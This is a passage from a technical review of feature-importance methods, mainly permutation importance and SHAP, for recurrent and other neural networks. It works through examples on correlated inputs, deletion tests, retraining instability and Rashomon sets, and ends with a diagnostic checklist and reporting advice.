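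Some studies of recurrent networks report importance scores computed on a different model. *Accurate surgery time prediction (ASTP) strategy based on artificial intelligence techniques* applies SHAP to an LSTM and permutation importance to a random forest, and reports the same ranking trend from both. This suggests that the two models rely on similar features, but not whether the two methods would agree on either model. The rankings could also match because a difference between the methods offset a difference between the models.

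The same study reports a negative permutation score for the day of the operation. Shuffling the day lowered the forest's average error by 0.07 minutes, from a baseline of 7.35 minutes. The change is about 1%, and the table doesn't report the spread across shuffles, so chance could easily explain it. The score also doesn't measure how the LSTM uses the day.

*Macroeconomic-aware forecasting of construction costs in developing countries* reports permutation scores for GRU and LSTM forecasts of Egyptian building costs, but according to its methods section, the scores come from random forests that predict the size of the error in the cost index. If forecasts tend to be worse when the exchange rate is high, the exchange rate will get a high score because it helps the forest predict the error, even if the recurrent network ignores it.

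### Which time steps matter

The studies differ on how much recurrent networks rely on recent data. Hriez's GRU depends mainly on the last four residuals, while Valensky and Mohaghegh's LSTM relies almost entirely on the latest day. Their CNN seems to use the two days before the latest one, but not the latest day itself, which they take as a sign that slightly older prices may be more predictive. The CNN's architecture could also explain this. Its first layer reads two neighbouring days at a time, and the next layer merges those outputs in pairs. If the window has an even number of days and the layers add no padding, the network discards the last output, which has no pair and is the only one that contains the latest day.

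Zhao and colleagues found much flatter profiles with their method, TempShap. The players are single cells, and each cell outside the coalition takes its feature's training mean. The payoff is the negative squared error of the forecast, so a positive value means keeping the cell lowers the error. TempShap is therefore closer to SAGE than to ordinary SHAP, but it keeps a separate value for each window and each step of the forecast. They tested an LSTM, a transformer and the linear forecaster DLinear on the Jena weather data, the oil temperature of an electrical transformer and exchange rates. Each model took 24 steps as input and forecast the next 24.

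If all 24 steps mattered equally, their average position would be 11.5, counting the oldest step as 0. Across the nine combinations of model and dataset, the average position weighted by importance was between 11.4 and 14.3, and no type of model consistently favoured recent steps. TempShap's profiles may be this flat partly because they average absolute values. A cell that lowers the error in half of the windows and raises it in the other half still gets a substantial score, whereas in a permutation score those effects would largely cancel.

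TempShap also found the right time steps in simulations where those steps were known. In one simulation, the target depended on one feature at three steps in the middle of the window and on another feature at three later steps. Cell-level Shapley values and shuffling each cell separately both located the two stretches. Zhao and colleagues compare their method with actual permutation only in this simulation, which suits shuffling one cell at a time because the readings are independent from one step to the next.

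### Redundant inputs

Removing one input at a time works less well when several inputs carry the same information. In *A Multi-Timestep LSTM Ensemble regressor for Enhanced Short-Term Runoff Prediction*, Saadatfar, Eshghi and Behdani (2026) forecast the flow of a river in north-west Iran with five LSTMs that read windows of two to six days. They ranked 17 inputs by permutation importance, the size of the model's gradients and the weights connecting each input to the LSTMs' gates, but did not use SHAP.

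The rank correlation between the permutation and gradient rankings in their table is only 0.43, and between the permutation and gate-weight rankings it is about −0.5. Some of the individual ranks are far apart:

| Input | Permutation | Gradients | Gate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day average flow | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| Precipitation, zone 1 | 8 | 15 | 1 |
| Temperature, zone 1 | 16 | 9 | 5 |
| Temperature, zone 2 | 17 | 7 | 4 |
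| Temperature, zone 3 | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| Temperature, zone 4 | 15 | 10 | 2 |

The four temperatures take the last four places by permutation, apparently because they are one temperature series with a fixed correction for each zone. Compared with zone 1, their published minimum, mean and maximum are all lower by 1.95 °C in zone 2, by 5.2 °C in zone 3 and by about 8.95 °C in zone 4. Saadatfar and colleagues rescaled every input to run from 0 to 1, which would make the four series identical.

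If the network weights the four series equally and responds linearly, each one's score is a sixteenth of their joint score. Their ranking in the last four places therefore does not show that the model ignores temperature. Testing that would require shuffling all four together. The study describes permutation importance as removing features one at a time, so it may not have shuffled them at all, but removing a single copy has the same weakness.

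Gate weights can also mislead because an input that hardly varies can have a large weight and still have little effect. Zone 1's precipitation has the largest gate weight, but it averages only about 0.03 after rescaling.

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of redundancy by simulating eight features. Two were equally noisy copies of a hidden signal that determined the target, and the other six were noise. The researchers trained LSTMs with ten random seeds and measured how much the loss rose when both copies were missing, which they called the pair's joint value. They then calculated how much of this value each method assigned to the pair. One of the methods, leave-one-out removal, replaces a single cell with its mean, where permutation importance would use a shuffled value, and leaves everything else intact.

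| Correlation between the copies | Leave-one-out | Linear prediction for leave-one-out | Cell-level Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50% ± 3 | 51% | 104% ± 8 |
| 0.80 | 42% ± 8 | 56% | 109% ± 10 |
| 0.20 | 84% ± 32 | 83% | 72% ± 47 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over the seeds. The linear prediction is the fraction 1/(1 + r) from the previous section, which is very accurate at a correlation of 0.98. For the Shapley values, a perfectly fitted linear model would give 100% at every correlation. At high correlation, the LSTM therefore behaves roughly like a linear model, and leave-one-out misses about half of the pair's value. At a correlation of 0.20, the results vary too much to distinguish the methods.

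This result does not hold for every Shapley calculation. Zhao and colleagues treated each feature's whole history as one player, which let them compute exact values from 256 coalitions, but the two copies together received 347% of their joint value (standard deviation 124). The split between them was uneven and varied by seed.

Both games start from a fully masked window and end with the intact one, so for a given network they divide the same total. If the pair gets about 240 percentage points more, the six noise features together must get that much less. The pair would still get 100% in a linear network, so the excess must come from how the LSTM responds to unusual inputs. Zhao and colleagues point out that removing a whole history at once takes the input far from realistic data when the copies are highly correlated. The LSTM then receives one copy that varies normally and another that stays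 flat for all 24 steps.

Exact calculation is therefore not enough to make the values reliable, which is another reason to treat near-copies as one player.

### Deletion tests

Real data have no known correct ranking of input importance, so researchers often use a deletion test. They remove inputs in ranked order, most important first, and consider a ranking better if the model's performance falls faster.

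Zhao and colleagues ranked the cells on 24 test windows and deleted them from 24 others, 10% at a time. Their score gives more weight to early drops in performance. They repeated the test with three training seeds for each of the nine combinations of model and dataset, for 27 runs in total. In the main version of the test, they replaced each deleted cell with its feature's mean. In a second version, a form of conditional removal, they used the same rankings and windows but replaced the deleted cells with estimates based on the remaining cells.

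| Ranking | Median score, means | Beats leave-one-out | Median score, conditional | Beats leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed Shapley | 0.93 | 26 of 27 | 0.10 | 11 of 27 |
| Absolute Shapley | 0.90 | 16 of 27 | 0.27 | 21 of 27 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.89 | – | 0.22 | – |

When means are used, the signed Shapley ranking almost always wins. Zhao and colleagues report a p-value below one in a million, but this treats the 27 runs as independent when they cover only nine combinations, three times each. Counting each combination once gives nine wins out of nine and a p-value of about 0.004, which is still strong evidence against chance.

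Shapley's advantage over leave-one-out varies a lot between datasets. For the LSTM, the signed Shapley ranking scored 1.12 on the Jena data, compared with 0.63 for leave-one-out. On the oil temperature data the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.93 and 0.92, because the target's own past dominates there and redundancy is rare.

A score above 1 means that at some point the partly deleted windows gave worse forecasts than fully deleted ones. This happens because the signed ranking deletes the helpful cells first and leaves in the harmful ones, which worsen the forecasts, so a ranking's score depends partly on the cells it leaves in. Ranking by absolute value removes most of the advantage, and the usual global SHAP ranking also uses absolute values.

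With conditional replacement, the signed Shapley ranking beat leave-one-out in only 11 of 27 runs. It beat PAX-TS, a method based on small local changes to the input, in only 3 of 27 runs, compared with 24 when deleted cells were replaced with their means. Poor estimates of the missing cells do not explain the reversal. The estimates were worse than simple means for 22 of the 72 sets of deleted cells that the researchers checked in the oil temperature data, but for none in the other two datasets. Without the oil temperature data, the signed ranking still beat leave-one-out in only 5 of 18 runs.

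A small example shows how the replacement rule can decide the winner. Suppose a perfectly fitted linear model has four identical sensors with a weight of 0.25 each and an unrelated feature with a weight of 0.45, all with variance 1. Loss-based Shapley importance gives each sensor 0.25 and the other feature 0.20, so the sensors come first. Leave-one-out gives them 0.06 and 0.20, so the other feature comes first. Deleting the top three inputs in each ranking raises the loss as follows:

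| Replacement | Shapley ranking | Leave-one-out ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Means | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Estimates from the remaining inputs | 0 | 0.20 |

The Shapley ranking does better when deleted sensors are replaced with their means, because it removes three of the sensors. Deleting those three does not affect the model's performance under conditional replacement, because the fourth sensor supplies all the information they would have contributed.

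Deletion tests therefore favour methods that remove inputs in the same way as the test. How missing values are filled explains only part of this advantage, since leave-one-out also filled them with means in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Shapley values average over coalitions with many cells missing, as in the later stages of a deletion test, whereas leave-one-out removes only one cell at a time.

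The same bias affects the earlier tests by Chen and colleagues and by Kim and Park, which also replaced inputs with means. A deletion test is most useful when it imitates a real situation. Replacing cells with means is the right test if a failed sensor will send its average value, but conditional replacement is better if software will estimate the missing readings from other sensors.

### One training run is not enough

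Even a well-matched comparison describes only the networks tested. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) studied how much explanations change when a network is retrained, in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*. Their networks took simulated maps of sea surface temperature as input, not sequences, and the study did not test permutation importance. But neighbouring points on such a map are correlated much like neighbouring readings in a time series.

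Krell and colleagues trained networks on a target that was a sum of separate functions, one for each of 460 grid cells, so the correct contribution of every cell was known. They strengthened the correlations between cells in stages, trained several networks at each stage and explained the networks with KernelSHAP and two gradient methods. Stronger correlation could make the explanations vary greatly from one network to another. Their analysis suggests that this happened mainly because the networks learned different ways to solve the same task, and less because the explanation methods failed. Grouping neighbouring cells into larger blocks made the explanations much more consistent.

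They also warn that tests which change one input at a time can give a correct explanation a low score. If the prediction changes only when several inputs change together, changing any one of them may have little effect, even though each contributes to the prediction.

These results matter for the sequence studies because most of their features are strongly correlated. Valensky and Mohaghegh describe one model of each type, and their five price columns are nearly identical, so a retrained LSTM could rank the prices differently without an error in either method. Zhao and colleagues repeated their deletion and redundancy experiments with several seeds, but their time profiles for real data come from single training runs, and they tested only one configuration of each model type. Krell and colleagues suggest using the variation between retrained networks as a warning sign, since it can reveal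 the influence of correlated inputs even when the true contributions are unknown.

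## How to find the cause of a disagreement and report it

Permutation importance and SHAP can rank the same features differently because of mismatched settings, a calculation error, chance, or a real difference in what they measure. The seven checks below distinguish between these causes. They are ordered from least work to most, ending with retraining.

### Seven checks, in order

1. Match the settings. Both methods should use the same network, test windows, replacement histories and players, usually whole feature histories. They should also explain the same output, because a feature that matters for the next hour's forecast may not matter for tomorrow's. Zhao and colleagues measure how soon a ranking settles as they add later forecast steps to it. If the disagreement disappears, mismatched settings caused it.
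2. Check the sum rule on a few dozen windows. If the SHAP values don't add up to the prediction minus the average background prediction, the estimator is at fault. New code also deserves a trial on a linear model, where a simple formula gives the exact values. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, did this with their own KernelSHAP code and found errors below 0.000005.
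3. Compare the gap with its error. Take the two features that swap places and divide the gap between their scores by the gap's standard error, using blocks of windows if the windows overlap. If either method can't separate the two features, there may be no disagreement to explain.
4. Replace the loss with the prediction. Keep the same shuffles, but average the squared change in the prediction. If this ranks the features as SHAP does, the use of the loss caused the disagreement. If it ranks them as permutation importance does, go on to step 5.
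5. Square the SHAP values before averaging them. If the ranking now matches the permutation ranking, the cause was the averaging of absolute values, as in the dam example. If it doesn't, the cause is the averaging over coalitions, which splits the credit for features that interact.
6. Score correlated features as a group with both methods. If the groups come out in the same order, the methods disagree only about features within a group.
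7. Retrain the network with other seeds and repeat the comparison. If only some of the networks show the disagreement, it comes from what those networks happened to learn.

### A worked case with three features

Suppose a linear network reads three features whose weighted histories, S1, S2 and S3, each have a variance of 1. S2 has a correlation of 0.9 with S1, and S3 is independent of both. The target is

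y = S1 + 0.03·S3 + noise

where the noise also has a variance of 1. S2 adds nothing to what S1 already provides, but training has given it a small negative weight:

| | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weight | 0.9 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Permutation score | 1.881 | −0.009 | 0.0018 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.718 | 0.040 | 0.024 |
| Mean squared change in prediction | 1.62 | 0.005 | 0.0018 |
| SAGE | 1.03 | −0.052 | 0.0009 |

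S1 comes first by every measure, but permutation importance ranks S3 second and SHAP ranks S2 second. Both calculations are exact and use marginal removal with whole histories, so both pass the first two checks.

For the third check, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, give a formula for the number of samples needed to separate two scores at the 5% level:

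n = (1.96 / gap)² × (v2 + v3)

Here v2 and v3 are the variances of the two features' scores across windows. For SHAP, the gap is 0.016 and about 19 independent windows are enough. Permutation importance needs about 460, even with unlimited reshuffles, because noise in the target affects every loss. With 460 windows, the test would still miss the difference about half the time. Doubling the number of windows raises the chance of detecting it to about 80%. An analyst with only 200 windows should collect more data before continuing.

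With enough windows, step 4 identifies the cause. The mean squared change in prediction removes only one feature at a time, as permutation importance does, but it ranks S2 above S3, as SHAP does. The two methods therefore disagree because permutation importance uses the loss, not because SHAP averages over coalitions. The SAGE values confirm this, since SAGE also averages over coalitions but uses the loss, and it ranks S2 last.

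The network gives S1 a weight of 0.9 when the best weight is 1, so its predictions contain too little of the signal that S1 and S2 share. The negative weight on S2 removes a little more. In the sign formula, w is −0.05 and b is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which gives the score of −0.009. SHAP depends only on the size of the weight, so it ranks S2 above S3.

Since step 4 has found the cause, step 5 is unnecessary, but the last two steps show how much the disagreement matters. As a group, S1 and S2 have a permutation score of 1.71 and a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.68, so both methods rank the group far above S3. Suppose another seed produces the same weights except for +0.05 on S2. The SHAP scores stay the same, but the permutation score of S2 becomes +0.009, and both methods rank it second. The new network is also slightly more accurate, with a loss of 1.004 instead of 1.022, so the disagreement revealed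 a small fault in the first network.

### Testing whether a ranking is stable

A full ranking involves many comparisons. Goldwasser and Hooker start at the top and test whether the highest score really exceeds all the others. If it does, they test the next score the same way, stopping at the first rank they can't confirm. The test allows for the possibility that a score ranks highest partly by luck.

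They tried the test on SHAP values for single predictions of neural networks, where the error comes from sampling coalitions. On German credit data, they could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs at the 5% level. More sampling would settle many of those cases. For a global ranking, the error comes from the choice of test windows, and more sampling of coalitions doesn't reduce it. The test also assumes independent samples, so overlapping windows would make it confirm too many ranks.

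A ranking that passes this test can still change when the network is retrained. Balfaqih and Arief trained models on 47 features to predict whether medical shipments would travel by air, and compared the SHAP rankings from 20 repetitions. They measured the overlap between two top-five lists as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for a random forest, but only 0.38 for their baseline neural network, whose top-five lists shared between two and three features on average. Each repetition also used a new split of the data, so retraining alone might have changed the lists less.

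Rank correlations over all the features can hide this instability. When Balfaqih and Arief compared the average rankings of different types of model, the correlations were between 0.83 and 0.98, mostly because the models gave similar ranks to the many features that hardly mattered. The average overlap of the top five features was only 0.44. The overlap at the top of the ranking is therefore worth reporting along with any correlation.

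Sengupta and colleagues propose a general index of stability, 1/(1 + d), where d is the average change in an explanation after a small change to the input, the network or the data. A version for sequence models compares explanations at neighbouring time steps. A method that gave every window the same explanation would get a perfect score of 1, so the index cannot show that an explanation is correct.

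### Why equally accurate networks can rely on different features

Many different models can be equally good, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect. A Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's. Fisher and colleagues define a feature's model class reliance as the range from its lowest to its highest permutation importance within that set.

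The range can be wide when features are redundant. If we leave S3 out of the worked case, the target is S1 plus noise, and the best model ignores S2. Two other models have losses only 5% higher:

| Weights of S1 and S2 | Loss | Permutation scores | Mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 2 and 0 | 0.80 and 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.40 and 0.40 |
| 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.05 | 4.35 and 0.45 | 1.20 and 0.40 |

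With a tolerance of 5%, the permutation score ranges from about 0.55 to 4.35 for S1 and from about −0.02 to 0.45 for S2. S1's range is well above zero, so every good linear model relies on S1. The range for S2 includes zero, so a model can predict well without S2.

Fisher and colleagues can compute such ranges for some simpler kinds of model, but they call the calculation an open problem for neural networks. The practical substitute is to train many networks and look at the spread of their scores. This can miss the extremes, so the true range may be wider.

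Agreement between networks can also depend on what varies between them. For *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their initial weights, only in the order of the training data, or only in the random dropout. On tabular data, changing the initial weights generally led to the least agreement about the top features. They used neither SHAP nor permutation importance, but their result is a good reason to change the initial weights in step 7.

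Even many seeds of one architecture may not be enough. In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) searched several types of model for those that performed within 5% of the best on a simplified version of the COMPAS data on reoffending. They rescaled the permutation scores so that each model's top feature scored 1. In a comparison set with only one type of decision tree, one indicator of prior offences scored near 0 or near 1 in most models. In the mixed set, which included 66 neural networks, it mostly scored between 0.25 and 0.6.

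*Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) shows that equally accurate time series models can produce differently shaped forecasts, and cites earlier work that found such models can rely on different features.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that this limits any ranking of strongly correlated features. If one good model relies more on income and another relies more on the ratio of debt to income, a ranking faithful to each model must order the two features differently. It therefore cannot stay the same after retraining, unless it leaves the two features tied. If the features are fully interchangeable, both orders are equally likely.

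Their remedy is to average the SHAP scores of many retrained models and report a tie where the average gap is too small. They recommend at least

2.71 × (σ / Δ)²

models, where Δ is the average gap between two features and σ is the standard deviation of that gap across models. This leaves about a 5% chance of getting the order wrong. If the SHAP gap of 0.016 between S2 and S3 had a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds, it would take 27 networks to settle the order. The averaged ranking describes what the training procedure tends to produce, so it may not match the one network that an organisation actually uses.

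### Should the permutation ranking decide which SHAP settings are right?

In *A Model Explanation Framework Aligning Shapley Contributions and Permutation Feature Importance*, Wang, Mao and colleagues at Amazon propose a different way to deal with disagreements. They treat the permutation ranking as the ground truth and choose the SHAP settings that agree with it best.

They tested this on a public IBM dataset of 1,470 employees, using an ensemble of boosted trees to predict who would leave. The data had 52 features once each category had its own column. They compared two SHAP settings for trees. The default, called tree-path dependent, estimates the effect of a missing feature from the number of training examples that went down each branch. The other, called interventional, is marginal removal with background data.

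Satisfaction with the work environment ranked second by permutation importance, third by interventional SHAP and 27th by SHAP's default setting. The permutation and interventional rankings shared 15 of their top 20 features. Wang and colleagues concluded that the interventional setting was the right one.

Their top-ten lists give only weak support for this. The permutation list shares four features with the interventional list and three with the default list. They don't report the top-20 overlap for the default setting. Two random lists of 20 from 52 features would share about eight, so an overlap of 15 is well above chance, but the count ignores rank. Monthly income ranks first by interventional SHAP and is missing from the permutation top ten.

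The permutation ranking may be the misleading one here. Monthly income and job level have a correlation of 0.95, so shuffling either one alone can understate its importance. The permutation top ten also includes the employee number, which looks like just an identifier. The test set has only about 294 employees, so the employee number's rank could easily be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the default setting moved credit from environment satisfaction to three job roles that correlate with it. But the correlations they report are at most 0.013, far too weak to explain a drop from second place to 27th.

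They also use the overlap to decide how many employees to explain. It reached 75% with 100 employees and stayed there for the full dataset, which they take as a sign that the SHAP ranking had settled. But the overlap can stay at 75% while the features in it change. Comparing the SHAP ranking from 100 employees with the one from all 1,470 would directly test whether the ranking had settled.

Even perfect agreement would not show that either ranking is right. With marginal removal, both methods run the model on the same unrealistic inputs, so both can be wrong in the same way, as they are when a model subtracts one copy of a noise feature from the other. Two exact rankings can also disagree, as they did in the product and dam examples. In the three-feature case, an analyst who adjusted the SHAP settings until the rankings matched would have hidden the fault in the network. Raskutti and colleagues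 would instead judge each method by its own target.

Part of the proposal is still useful. A feature that ranks second by one method and 27th by the other is worth investigating. The interventional setting is also preferable for this comparison because it removes features in the same way as permutation importance. This reason follows from step 1 and doesn't require a ground truth.

### Choosing a measure for the purpose

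SHAP is the method to use for explaining one prediction, because a permutation score is an average over many windows. SHAP's background data should fit the question. Windows from the whole year help explain why today's forecast is unusual for the year, while windows from the same month explain why it is unusual for the season.

Permutation scores with intervals, computed separately for each season or type of event, can show which inputs hurt accuracy. SHAP can't find these inputs because it doesn't use outcomes.

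The way to test whether a sensor can be dropped is to retrain the network without it and compare the two networks' losses on new windows. If the concern is that the sensor might fail while the network is in use, the right test is instead to feed the existing network whatever the failed sensor would send and measure the rise in loss.

An audit of a sensitive feature, such as age or race, needs a measure based on the prediction, because a network can use the feature without becoming more accurate. In the worked case, for example, S2 changes the predictions but has a negative permutation score. The audit should also score the feature together with its likely proxies, because the network may get the same information from them.

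If the model is secret, the auditor can study models that imitate it. Fisher and colleagues did this for COMPAS and concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies are probably not the dominant factors in its scores. The conclusion depends on their assumption that at least one of the good imitations relies on those features as much as COMPAS does.

Caraker and colleagues argue that SHAP audits for proxy discrimination are unreliable when features are strongly correlated, because retraining can reverse the result. This is a serious problem for claims about a training procedure. An audit can still be right about one fixed network, but the auditor has to repeat it after each retraining.

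Scientific claims need the most caution. In their 2024 guide, Ewald and colleagues show that a feature can have a positive permutation score but be unrelated to the target on its own, even when the features are independent of each other. Suppose the target is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Neither coin alone helps predict the target, but a perfect model uses both, so both have positive scores. A score of zero also doesn't prove that a feature is unrelated to the target. If a feature affects only how widely the target varies, the best model under squared error doesn't use it.

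A claim that a feature carries information the others lack should rest on LOCO or conditional permutation, checked with several types of model. Seeing how the ranking changes as inputs are added also helps. In EGU's *What machine learning can and cannot tell us about floods*, the hydrologist Emma Ford describes doing this with random forests that estimate winter floods in Britain. Her team added location, weather patterns, catchment characteristics and rainfall in groups and recomputed the SHAP values. Which variables mattered most depended on the data included, the model, the explanation method and the spatial scale. Ford therefore treats importance as evidence of how a model behaves under a particular setup, and warns against reading it as a ranking of the real causes of floods.

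### What to report

Balfaqih and Arief give enough detail for others to repeat their SHAP calculation. They used 25 background examples chosen by clustering, 400 coalitions for each prediction, and 100 explained predictions per model in each of 20 repetitions. For a recurrent network, a complete report should state:

- The architecture, the training seeds and the loss on the test windows.
- Whether the scores describe one trained network or the average over retrained ones. The software package *xplainfi* treats these as separate quantities, called model importance and learner importance.
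- The dates, length and spacing of the test windows, the gap between them and the training data, and roughly how many independent windows they are worth.
- The players, any groups of features, and the rule that formed the groups.
- The source and number of the replacement histories, and whether removal was marginal or conditional.
- For permutation importance, the loss, the number of shuffles, and whether the score is a difference or a ratio.
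- For SHAP, the estimator and its software version, the number of coalitions or joining orders, the output explained, and the largest error in the sum rule. For a classifier, this includes whether the output is a probability or log-odds.
- The scores themselves, with their signs and intervals, and any ties. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* separates three sources of error: bias in what the model learned, variation between trained models, and random sampling in the importance calculation. The report should say which of these each interval covers.
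- Both rankings if they disagree, and the check that identified the cause. In the worked case, this would be the mean squared change in prediction, along with the permutation scores from the other seeds.
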